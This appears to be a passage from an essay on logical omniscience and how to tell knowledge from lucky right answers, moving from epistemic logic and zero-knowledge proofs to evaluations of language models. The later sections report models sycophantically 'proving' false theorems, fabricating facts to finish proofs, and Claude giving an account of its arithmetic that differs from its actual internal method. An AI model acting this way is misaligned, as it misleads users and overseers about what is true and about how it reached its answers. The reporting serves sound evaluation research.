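Stalnaker accepted that everyone with any beliefs believes the one necessary proposition. He defended this by arguing that reports of belief are sometimes about sentences. "Zoe does not believe that 4657 is prime" can mean that Zoe does not believe that the sentence "4657 is prime" is true. That sentence could have been false, since "prime" could have meant "even". Its truth is therefore contingent, and Zoe can be ignorant of it in the same way that she is ignorant of the dog.

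Speaks objects that this defence doesn't work for people who understand the sentence. Suppose Zoe believes that "4657 is prime" means that 4657 is prime. In every world where the sentence means that, it is true. So the truth of the sentence follows from something Zoe believes, and on Stalnaker's theory she believes everything that follows. The defence explains the ignorance of someone who doesn't know English, but not that of someone who understands the question and hasn't done the division.

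Stalnaker also suggested that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments, each consistent, without combining them. Zoe could then keep her belief about what the sentence means in one compartment and her doubt about its truth in another. Williamson replies in *Metametaphysics and Semantics* that this misdescribes people who wonder whether a sentence is true, because they use their understanding of the sentence to consider the question and so can't be keeping the two in separate compartments.

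Another difficulty is that mathematical knowledge does not depend on any one language. A French speaker who knows no English can know that 4657 is prime without having any opinion about an English sentence. Alonzo Church raised this kind of objection against sentence-based theories of belief, and *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information* (Nuffer 2009) argues that Stalnaker failed to avoid it.

Williamson accepts that there is only one necessary proposition, but adds that people think it in different forms, which he calls guises. Everybody knows the proposition under the guise "2 + 2 = 4", but hardly anybody knew it under the guise of Fermat's Last Theorem until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Williamson thinks the same thing happens with contingent truths. "Furze" and "gorse" are two names for the same shrub, but someone who learned "furze" from a bush in flower and "gorse" from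 a bare one may believe that there is furze in Edinburgh and doubt that there is gorse there.

This gives the right result for Zoe, who doesn't know the necessary truth under the guise "4657 is prime". It helps less with Will, who believes it under that guise because of his guru. Williamson's account allows Will to differ from someone who has tried all nineteen divisors, but something other than the proposition or its guise must explain the difference.

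### Omniscience as an idealisation

Another way to defend the theory is to say that it was never about ordinary people. Hawke and Özgün, in *Truthmaker Semantics for Epistemic Logic*, distinguish three questions using the example of Jane, who is a lawyer, and Cantor's theorem, which says that every set has more subsets than members:

- Does everyone who knows that Jane is a lawyer know Cantor's theorem? Obviously not.
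- Would an ideal reasoner who knew that Jane is a lawyer know Cantor's theorem? Yes, because the theorem can be established by reasoning alone, and an ideal reasoner has unlimited time and memory for it.
- Does knowing that Jane is a lawyer give anyone a reason to believe Cantor's theorem? No, though knowing the axioms of set theory does.

Hintikka's logic describes what an ideal reasoner would know, so it is a good theory of which facts a person's evidence leaves open, but it doesn't describe what the person has worked out.

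Engineers often don't need a machine to compute what it knows. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) describes an "external" notion of knowledge, based on the information in a machine's state. If a computer in a network could be in its present state only if another computer has received a message, then it "knows" in this sense that the message has arrived. The designer makes this judgement, and the computer does not have to calculate anything. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi) points out that omniscience does no harm in many analyses of this kind. It matters when the question is whether the machine itself can compute the answer.

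Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's replies to the problem fail. Jago also finds that a reply by M. J. Cresswell, once repaired, becomes a theory of knowledge as a relation to sentences, which defenders of possible worlds had wanted to avoid. Treating what someone knows as a list of sentences avoids omniscience, since any sentence can be left off, but it does not explain why some sentences are on the list and others are not.

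### Requiring every consequence

Omniscience gives people beliefs they don't have. A definition can also make omniscience a requirement for having any belief at all. Fierro and colleagues do this in "belief+", the demanding sense of belief in their true-belief definition of knowledge. A system believes+ a statement p if it meets three conditions:

1. It believes p, meaning that it gives p high confidence.
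2. It believes every statement that follows from p.
3. It believes no statement that implies that p is false.

The idea comes from Sartwell, who held that a belief can exist only as part of a system of beliefs. Fierro and colleagues illustrate it with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. They say that someone who believes the conjecture must also believe the definition of a prime number and can't believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

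No finite system meets the second condition. The statement "4657 is prime" implies "4657 is prime or 4659 is prime", and we can keep adding alternatives forever. Eventually the sentence is too long for a given machine to read, so the machine can't give it high confidence.

More memory would not be enough in general. Suppose p is the basic axioms of arithmetic joined by "and". An argument similar to the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program that always stops with a yes or a no can answer yes to everything the axioms prove and no to everything they refute. So even a computer with unlimited memory that answered every question could not believe+ the axioms. The requirement is stricter if we define "follows from" by possible worlds, because every necessary truth then follows from every statement, and nobody believes+ anything without believing all of mathematics.

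An examiner couldn't check belief+ either. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every pair of statements, whether one follows from the other. An examiner could list the consequences of a statement one after another, but the list has no end. Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a large sample. A wrong answer shows that the system lacks belief+, but no number of right answers shows that the system has it.

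The third condition also excludes some sensible people. Llama-3 failed the platypus test because Fierro and colleagues combined its two answers about laying eggs into one belief that contradicts "platypuses are mammals". Hawke and Özgün discuss a historian who knows every claim in her new book but accepts that a book of that length probably contains a mistake. If we combine "there is a mistake in the book" with all her claims except one, the result implies that the remaining claim is false. This is true whichever claim we leave out, so by the standard applied to Llama-3, she doesn't believe+ any of them.

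Fierro and colleagues describe an approximation to belief+ that some researchers have built. This "belief bank" is an extra component that stores a model's answers and adjusts them to make them as consistent as possible. It covers only the consequences its designers sample, and it may leave some contradictions in place. The predictive-accuracy definition from Fierro and colleagues has less trouble because it covers only relevant consequences and allows some errors, but someone still has to decide which consequences of a theorem are relevant.

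### Information about a fact that cannot vary

Flint instead tries to define knowledge physically in a series of essays, *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021). Flint asks what it means, at the level of physics, to say that knowledge is accumulating in part of a sealed shipping container, without assuming that the container holds any minds, computers or beliefs.

One natural answer uses mutual information. The entropy of a thing measures how uncertain its state is, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty that the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which learning the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. If H stands for entropy and I for mutual information,

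I(system; fact) = H(system) + H(fact) − H(system and fact together).

Suppose a computer with a camera looks for an object that is equally likely to be in any of eight places in the container. The mutual information between the computer's memory and the object's position is zero before it looks and three bits afterwards, because three yes-or-no questions pick out one place from eight. To measure the mutual information, Flint would run the system many times with the object in different places.

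The mutual information between a system and a fact can't exceed the entropy of the fact, and a fact that cannot vary has zero entropy. So on this definition no system knows anything about a necessary truth, and neither does a mathematician who has proved it. For example, 4657 is always prime, so the state of a computer can't make that more or less certain.

We could get a positive amount of information by using the probabilities of someone who hasn't worked out whether 4657 is prime. But that amount would depend on the person's ignorance, and Flint wanted a definition that depends on the physical system.

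We can also choose the number at random. If it is an odd number between 4600 and 4700, whether it is prime has an entropy of about 0.8 bits. The answers of a program that tries divisors carry all 0.8 bits, while those of a system that calls every odd number prime carry none, because they are always the same. This correctly distinguishes the two systems, but the question itself also carries all 0.8 bits, because the number determines whether it is prime. Calculation can't add to that information, so a slip of paper with "4657" on it has as much information about the answer, in this sense, as a computer that has finished the division.

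Flint rejected the mutual-information account for other reasons. Light from the object reaches the computer's camera but also leaves tiny traces on its metal case, so the case may carry as much information about the object as the computer's memory does. In the discussion of the essay, readers replied that these traces would mix with those of many other events, and that less precise measurements would not detect them. This reply doesn't answer Flint's other example, a computer that uses a microscope to map its own circuits. The mutual information between a thing and itself always equals its entropy, so by this measure any object, even a rock, is already a perfect map of itself. The mapping therefore doesn't increase the computer's mutual information with itself, although the computer is learning about itself.

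Flint concludes that knowledge requires information that is also useful and accessible. Arithmetic suggests that knowledge doesn't always require information, at least if mathematicians know theorems. When they prove a theorem, they seem to gain mostly accessibility.

### Explicit belief and awareness

Hintikka mentioned, but did not favour, a reading of his logic on which it describes what follows from a person's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) developed this reading into a theory. A system's explicit beliefs are the relatively few that it actually holds. Its implicit beliefs include all the logical consequences of these, and logical omniscience applies only to implicit belief.

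Levesque described explicit belief using situations instead of possible worlds. A situation can make a statement true, false, neither or both. Zoe need not explicitly believe "either 4657 is prime or it isn't", because a situation may leave out numbers. She may also explicitly believe "the key is in the drawer or in the coat" and "the key is not in the drawer" without explicitly believing that it is in the coat.

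Levesque wanted a theory that suited the databases of facts in AI programs, and he showed that a computer can quickly work out many of the consequences of explicit belief. But his believers are still, in effect, perfect reasoners in a weaker logic, and each explicit belief automatically has infinitely many consequences. Anyone who explicitly believes that 4657 is prime also explicitly believes that it is prime or the moon is made of cheese, and every longer sentence of that form.

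*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) extended Levesque's logic to several agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs. It also introduced a second logic, in which people explicitly believe something if they implicitly believe it and are aware of it. This explains why someone who has never come across prime numbers has no explicit beliefs about them. But if being aware of a statement means understanding it, everyone who understands "4657 is prime" explicitly believes it, because everyone already believes it implicitly. We could avoid this by saying that people are aware only of the statements they can work out within a certain time, but that would define awareness in terms of computation.

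### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

Halpern and colleagues define explicit knowledge in terms of computation. They give each agent an algorithm that takes a statement and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent explicitly knows the statement if the algorithm returns "yes". The agent need not be logically omniscient, because the algorithm can return "yes" for the axioms of arithmetic and "don't know" for a theorem that follows from them.

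The algorithm could be wrong, so we can require it to be sound, meaning that it returns "yes" only when the agent implicitly knows the statement. This is a serious requirement for contingent facts. An algorithm whose output is based on a guess about where a dog is will sometimes return "yes" when the agent's information leaves the matter open. The requirement is much weaker for necessary truths, because every agent implicitly knows them all, so the algorithm only has to avoid returning "yes" for falsehoods.

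Suppose a program answers "yes" to "4657 is prime" and "don't know" to everything else. It is sound, and by this definition it knows that 4657 is prime, even if its author chose the number by tossing a coin. Gullible Joe's 8-ball raises the same problem. The definition excludes a system that calls every odd number prime, but only because that system is wrong about other numbers.

Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, extend the theory to algorithms that make random choices and are sometimes wrong. They treat a "yes" from such an algorithm as evidence. This is useful in arithmetic because the fastest ways to recognise large primes use such algorithms. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, uses a randomly chosen number to look for a sign that the number under test is composite. It never finds one if the number is prime. If the number is an odd composite, a single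 run misses the sign at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is less than one in a million.

These chances come from the test's random choices, since whether 4657 is prime is not a matter of chance. The evidence depends on how the same test treats composite numbers, which we can find out in the actual world without imagining that 4657 might have been composite.

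### Answering a whole family of questions

In 2011 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an account that deals with such families of questions from the start. He began with the largest prime known at the time, 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer computing project, had found it.

Aaronson asked why nobody could beat the record for the largest known prime by announcing "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". There are infinitely many primes, so exactly one number fits this description, and anyone can write a program that would eventually print it. Yet nobody would say that we know this prime the way we know 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1.

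His explanation is that we have a fast way to turn "2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" into digits. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question or answer. We have no method that provably finds the next prime in polynomial time. Trying every divisor up to the square root also takes longer than polynomial time. It takes at most a few dozen divisions for 4657, but about ten times as many for every two extra digits.

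This led Aaronson to suggest, more generally, that knowing how to answer a kind of question in a reasonable time is more basic than knowing that a particular statement is true. He used an example from Stalnaker. Most people can work out whether 43 × 37 is 1591, for instance by computing 40² − 3². Far fewer can find the prime factors of 1591, though the two answers have the same content. Stalnaker wondered whether people who can do the multiplication but not the factoring know the factors. On Aaronson's account, they know a fast method for multiplying but not one for factoring, and it isn't puzzling that someone could have one without the other.

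Someone who can compute two things quickly can usually feed the result of one into the other, but this doesn't bring back omniscience by letting them compute everything. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave rules for building new fast methods from old ones, starting from simple operations such as addition and multiplication, and the rules produce exactly the methods that run in polynomial time. A person with every ability that follows from these rules could still be ignorant of a great deal, including how to play perfect chess on boards of every size, which mathematicians have proved takes longer than polynomial time.

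Aaronson did not think he had solved the problem of omniscience, and he raised several objections to his own account. One is that it does not explain how anyone learns a new method. If a person's abilities already include every fast method, they have none left to learn, unless people can have an ability without knowing that they have it. Allowing for that would require a separate account of what people know about their methods.

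Aaronson also saw that one question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is a case of "Is this large number composite?", which people find hard, and also of "Is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which is easy. He answers that a person knows the answer if they have a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it. Choosing the family raises the same difficulty that defenders of safety face in describing a method. A system that calls every odd number prime has a fast method for "Is this number, which is 4657, prime?", so we need a reason not to count that as a family.

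A further difficulty is that the definition of "fast" doesn't determine whether any single case can feasibly be solved. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take about 10⁶⁰ steps. Because that number is fixed, the method technically counts as fast, though nobody could ever run it. Aaronson replies that such mismatches are rare in practice. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an examiner who has only one theorem to ask about.

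He accepts that a proof of Cramér's conjecture would make "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" a known prime by his standard. The conjecture implies that the gaps between primes are small enough for a program to find the next one in polynomial time by testing each number in turn. The prime would become known although nobody had run the program and its speed had not changed, so his standard depends on what people can prove about a method as well as on the method itself.

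### Proving that one has a number

Cryptographers have a narrower definition of knowledge that a machine can meet and an examiner can check. It applies to statements that have a witness, which is data that makes the statement easy to verify. For example, a factor is a witness that a number is composite. In 1989 Claus Schnorr published a way for someone to show that they have a particular kind of witness without revealing it.

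A small version uses arithmetic modulo 23, where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 2 are then as follows.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2, modulo 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The eleventh power is 1 again, and the list repeats, so exponents matter only modulo 11. Let y be 13. It is a necessary truth that y is some power of 2 modulo 23, and we can show this without finding which power. The eleventh power of 13 is 1, and the only numbers with that property are the eleven in the table. If a system answers "yes, y is a power of 2", that doesn't show whether it has the exponent, which mathematicians call the discrete logarithm of y.

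The exponent is x = 7. Anyone can read it off the table here, but cryptographers choose primes so large that nobody could write out such a table, and no fast way for an ordinary computer to find x is publicly known. Someone who has x can prove it like this:

1. The prover picks a secret random number r from 0 to 10 and sends the examiner 2 to the power r, the commitment. If r is 3, the commitment is 8.
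2. The examiner picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 4.
3. The prover answers with r plus the challenge times x, modulo 11. Here 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which leaves 9.
4. The examiner checks that 2 to the power of the answer equals the commitment times y to the power of the challenge. On one side, 2⁹ is 6. On the other, 13⁴ is 18, and 8 × 18 = 144, which is also 6.

The examiner doesn't learn x, because the random r disguises it. To see why a correct answer is nevertheless evidence that the prover has x, suppose the examiner had sent 5 instead. The answer would have been 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which leaves 5. Anyone who has both answers can eliminate r by subtracting one from the other:

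x = (9 − 5) / (4 − 5) = −4 = 7, modulo 11.

So a prover who can answer two different challenges to the same commitment can work out x. It follows that a cheat who can't work out x can answer at most one of the eleven challenges, and must hope the examiner sends it. For instance, a cheat who expects the challenge 4 can choose the answer 1 and work backwards to a commitment of 18, which passes the check because 18 × 18 = 324 leaves a remainder of 2, which equals 2¹. If the examiner sends 5 instead, the right answer is 8, and the cheat can't find it without solving the original problem. Cheating works one time in eleven, and five times in a row about once in 161,000 attempts.

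The written record of a run is worthless as evidence, because a person who knows nothing about x can produce as many valid records as they like by choosing the challenge first. For example, the numbers 18, 4 and 1 pass the examiner's check just as well as 8, 4 and 9. Checking a record is therefore a trivial verification. The examiner gets evidence from a live run only because the prover has to send the commitment before seeing the challenge.

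Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich gave the standard definition in 1992. Suppose a machine passes with probability p, and a prover without the witness could pass by luck with probability k (1/11 in the example). A test is a proof of knowledge if a single procedure, the extractor, can obtain the witness from any machine for which p is greater than k. The extractor runs the machine repeatedly and may return it to an earlier state to try another challenge, which is impossible with a person but straightforward with a program that one can copy. Its average running time must be no more than a fixed power of the length of the statement, divided by p − k.

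The same extractor has to work for every y. If the definition covered only y = 13, the extractor could print 7 without using the machine, and every machine that passed, by whatever means, would count as knowing x. Any fixed necessary truth causes the same problem, and Bellare and Goldreich avoid it in much the same way as Aaronson, by defining knowledge over a family of questions.

A machine that passes has the witness, or could quickly compute it from what it has, but it need not understand anything. A program that stores the number 7 and can multiply and add will pass every time, even if it can't find the discrete logarithm of 12 or say what a logarithm is. The test also doesn't show where the number came from. The prover may have calculated it, stolen it or been told it, and may even be relaying messages to and from someone else who has it.

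The same is true of theorems. A formal proof is a witness that a statement is provable, because each step is easy to check even when the proof was hard to find. Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986, under a standard assumption about encryption, that anyone with a witness of reasonable length for any easily checked statement can convince others of the statement without revealing the witness. A system could use such a method to show that it had a proof of a famous conjecture while keeping the proof secret, but a system that had only copied the proof could do the same.

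For some truths, no one has found a short witness. If White can win from a position in a large enough version of chess, the winning strategy has to cover every reply by Black and can be far too long to write down. The length of a witness can also depend on the rules of proof. A person can see at once that 1,001 pigeons can't each have a separate hole if there are only 1,000 holes. But in some of the simple proof systems that computers use, the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, so that person could not produce the witness that such a system requires.

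## Finding out whether a right answer came from a reliable method

Since nobody can make 4657 composite, an examiner who wants to know how a system got it right has to ask about other numbers.

### True statements and their false neighbours

Suppose an examiner asks a system whether "4603 is prime" is true, then "4621 is prime", and so on through all twelve primes between 4600 and 4700. A system that always answers "true" gets full marks, and so does one that tries every divisor. The verification is trivial, even though the twelve questions are different, because the test contains no false statements.

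Once it does, two rates describe the result. The hit rate is the share of true statements that the system calls true. The false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that it calls true. A system that pays no attention to the statement has the same rate for both, so the difference between them measures how well it tells true from false. On a test with equally many true and false statements,

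accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2.

A system that always answers "true" has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the difference between them is zero and its accuracy is 50%.

Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the factor by which an answer of "true" multiplies the odds that the statement is true. If the rates are 90% and 30%, the answer triples the odds. For a system that always answers "true", the ratio is 1, so its answers don't change the odds.

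The examiner's choice of false statements also matters. Many pupils learn to reject even numbers, numbers ending in 5, and numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. The table shows how many numbers between 4600 and 4700 each method would classify as prime.

| Method | The 12 primes | All 38 odd composites | The 16 odd composites not divisible by 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every odd number prime | 12 | 38 | 16 |
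| Use the school rule | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Try every divisor | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The school rule has a false-alarm rate of 42% on all the odd composites, so it looks mediocre but far from useless. On the 16 in the last column, it does no better than always answering "true". A false statement exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut would accept it. A good false neighbour for "4657 is prime" is "4687 is prime". The school rule accepts 4687 because it ends in 7 and its digits add up to 25, but it is composite, with 43 as its smallest prime factor.

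Tests of language models have had the same problem with one-sided questions. In the main part of *FormInv* (2026), a test of whether models judge a theorem the same way when its wording changes, 94% of the answers were "true". A small pilot added five false theorems and asked eight models 25 questions about them. All eight did better than a system that always answers "true", and two, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, rejected every false theorem. Several others accepted the claim that two sets A and B are equal whenever everything in A is also in B. Five false theorems were enough to reveal this error, though they are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

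A test made only of false statements has the opposite flaw, as Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, found with a small model of their own. They trained it on 3,026 pairs of statements from research papers, each with one true statement and one subtly altered. On a public test of 61 false statements, the share it rejected rose from 40.4% to 86.9% after training, but a model that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. On a set of 200 true and 200 false statements, the trained model rejected 79% of the false ones but also 51.5% of the true ones, for an accuracy of 63.75%. A rejection from it therefore raises the odds that a statement is false by only about half.

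The model did learn something, because before training it rejected true and false statements equally often. Its judgement is best when it gives the two members of a pair different verdicts. It did this 41% of the time, and in those cases it was right about which was which 84.1% of the time.

Examiners can also ask a model for evidence that its answer is right. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) used puzzles where the model has to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies every condition. Models could score deceptively well by answering "satisfiable" too often. The test therefore also required them to give a satisfying assignment, called a witness, which exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

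### Asking for proofs of false theorems

A request for a proof puts more pressure on a model than a true-or-false question, because it presupposes that the theorem is true. Researchers call the tendency to go along with what a user says sycophancy. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured it with 504 false statements based on problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A language model used each problem's official solution to write an altered version, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist revised the results, discarding those that were meaningless or too obviously false. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with six given corners. The altered version asks for a proof of the false claim that the difference is 40.

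GPT-5, the best of the ten models, produced a "proof" for 29.0% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.2%, although it solved nearly half of the original problems. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 95% of the time.

Petrov and colleagues also compared each model's responses to a false statement with its attempt at the true original. On the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false versions where it had failed to prove the original, and 21.5% where it had succeeded. We would expect roughly this difference if a model with a good method for a problem also tends to notice when the problem is wrong. But in more than a fifth of the cases where GPT-5 could prove a theorem, it also "proved" something incompatible with it.

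Some of this may be obedience rather than ignorance. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check whether a statement was correct before trying to prove it, the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote proofs of false statements fell by 34.1 points. In another experiment, they made it look as though the model had proposed the false theorem itself, and rates rose by as much as 15.6 points. Whether a model writes a proof therefore depends on how the request is presented as well as on the mathematics.

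Mathematicians who graded models' proofs for *QEDBENCH* (2026) described several such failures. When asked to prove a partly false claim about networks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up facts to complete the argument. GPT-5 Pro identified the claim as false but then offered a proof of a different false claim. Given a false claim in algebra, a version of OpenAI's o3 did all the work needed to refute it but still concluded that it was correct.

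*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for newer models on 87 false statements, made by altering the abstracts of research papers from February to April 2026. A model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 95% and 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so two models can be nearly equal at proving true theorems and still differ greatly in how often they accept false statements.

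This test also consists only of false statements, so a model that declined every request would get a perfect score. This matters less for GPT-5.5, whose Olympiad score shows that it does not decline every request. A better test would mix flawed and sound problems, as the SOOHAK collection does. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that 99 of SOOHAK's 439 newly written problems have a deliberate flaw, and that every model spotted the flaw in fewer than half of those 99.

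### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Whether an argument is valid is also a matter of necessity, and a model could judge it by the shortcut of accepting arguments whose conclusions sound true. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, separated validity from plausibility using syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid but has a false conclusion. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true.

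One study used 40 syllogisms and three variants of each, made by reversing the order of the premises, replacing the nouns with nonsense words such as "blargs", or both. None of these changes affects validity. Fourteen models judged all 160 syllogisms under twelve combinations of settings. Six of the models were right more than 95% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 99.6% of the time.

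The published scores allow us to work out approximate hit and false-alarm rates, counting a hit when a model accepts a valid argument.

| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0% | 99 points |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 42.8% | 0.3% | 42 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93.1% | 54% | 39 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9% | 41.9% | 39% | 3 points |

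Qwen3-Next Thinking and Gemma were about equally good at telling valid from invalid arguments, but Qwen rejected most of the valid ones and Gemma accepted most of the invalid ones. On a test made only of valid arguments, Gemma would have looked excellent and Qwen would have scored below chance.

Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias by comparing accuracy on arguments where validity and plausibility agree with accuracy on those where they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models did better when the two agreed, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. Some of this gap is probably an artefact, because Poddar and colleagues counted the nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which left 64 arguments that were invalid and unbelievable but only 18 that were valid and believable. A system that answered "invalid" every time would be right on 78% of the arguments where validity and plausibility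 agree and 26% of those where they conflict, so it would show a belief bias of 52 points even though plausibility had no effect on its answers.

Qwen3-Next Thinking's measured bias was 28 points, and a system that ignored the subject matter but had the same hit and false-alarm rates would show about 30. Gemma's bias was −14 points, while such a system would show about −25, so plausibility does seem to have influenced Gemma. The result for the four most accurate models is secure, because they were right more than 97% of the time on both kinds of argument and plausibility made less than two points' difference.

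### Changing the numbers and the wording

An examiner can also change a problem in ways that shouldn't make it harder. In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates. They then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. A model that had only memorised the published problems should do worse on the new versions.

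Most of the 25 models scored lower when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in the problems. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and one small model's accuracy varied by about 15 points between sets of altered problems. The researchers also tried adding irrelevant remarks, which cut accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training text and could not reason logically.

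That conclusion has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the models, accounting for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant when the worked examples that came with each question were presented in any of four other ways. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant remarks. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested distracting material on the same 100 problems, and accuracy collapsed only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger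 models also handled most changes of format and wording.

A model can also write a short program and have a computer run it, which should eliminate arithmetic errors. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found this to be the least robust of the methods it compared on GSM-Symbolic. If the model misreads the problem when it writes the program, the computer correctly carries out the wrong calculation, so the method as a whole can be unreliable even when the computer's arithmetic is reliable.

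### Problems with no published answer

If only the numbers in a familiar problem are changed, an AI system can still imitate the old solution. A stricter way to exclude memorised answers is to use problems whose solutions nobody has published. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set ten such problems, under the name First Proof. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that the questions came from their own unpublished research. The mathematicians encrypted the solutions and released them after a week.

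According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts accepted only two. Because the systems were confident every time, their confidence was no evidence of which proofs were right. OpenAI then tried a model that it was still training and believed that six of its proofs were probably right, though mathematicians soon raised doubts about at least one of them.

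Results on a second batch of ten problems were better. Scientific American reports that GPT-5.5 Pro got four or five right. A system that was built around the same model and could query Claude and Gemini when it was stuck got six or seven.

Two correct proofs out of ten new problems are better evidence of a mathematical method than a perfect score on old ones, because the systems could not have copied the solutions and a research-level proof is too long and specific to get right by guessing. Once the solutions are public, however, later models may have been trained on them, so the examiner has to know when a model's training ended as well as when the problem appeared.

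### How a model adds two numbers

Varied questions provide only indirect evidence of a method, but researchers can sometimes look for the method inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 when it answers immediately. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, recognising that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

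Schools don't teach addition this way, but the method is sound if the estimate is off by less than five. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so only one of them can be that close to the estimate. The model used the same last-digit process in other settings, such as working out a journal's year from its volume number, so it was not simply recalling the answer to "36 + 59".

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had used the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That explanation justifies 95, but it doesn't describe the process the researchers found. An examiner who accepts a sound rationale as proof of knowledge, as the justified-belief definition allows, would credit the model with a method it had not used. The case is different when a model writes out its working before answering, because the later steps can depend on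 what it has written.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, found that several open models, including Llama 3, do simple arithmetic by combining many partial patterns. The researchers examined individual neurons, the small units whose activity makes up the model's calculation, in the parts of each model that matter most for arithmetic. Many neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers that fit it. No single neuron determined the answer, but the correct one usually got the most support from the neurons combined. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem hurt the model's accuracy on that problem much more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

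Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. An examiner therefore can't assume that errors are spread evenly. A program that tries divisors works the same way on every number it can handle, but a collection of rules of thumb may fail wherever too few of them apply. A thousand correct sums in one range would then be little evidence of accuracy in another. Both studies examined models that are now old. Anthropic's researchers also said that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

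### Probes for the truth of arithmetic statements

A probe is a small program that researchers train to detect information in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. To build a probe for truth, they give the model many statements, record its activations, label each statement true or false, and look for a pattern in the activations that separates the true statements from the false ones. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and classifies the statement as true if the total is high enough.

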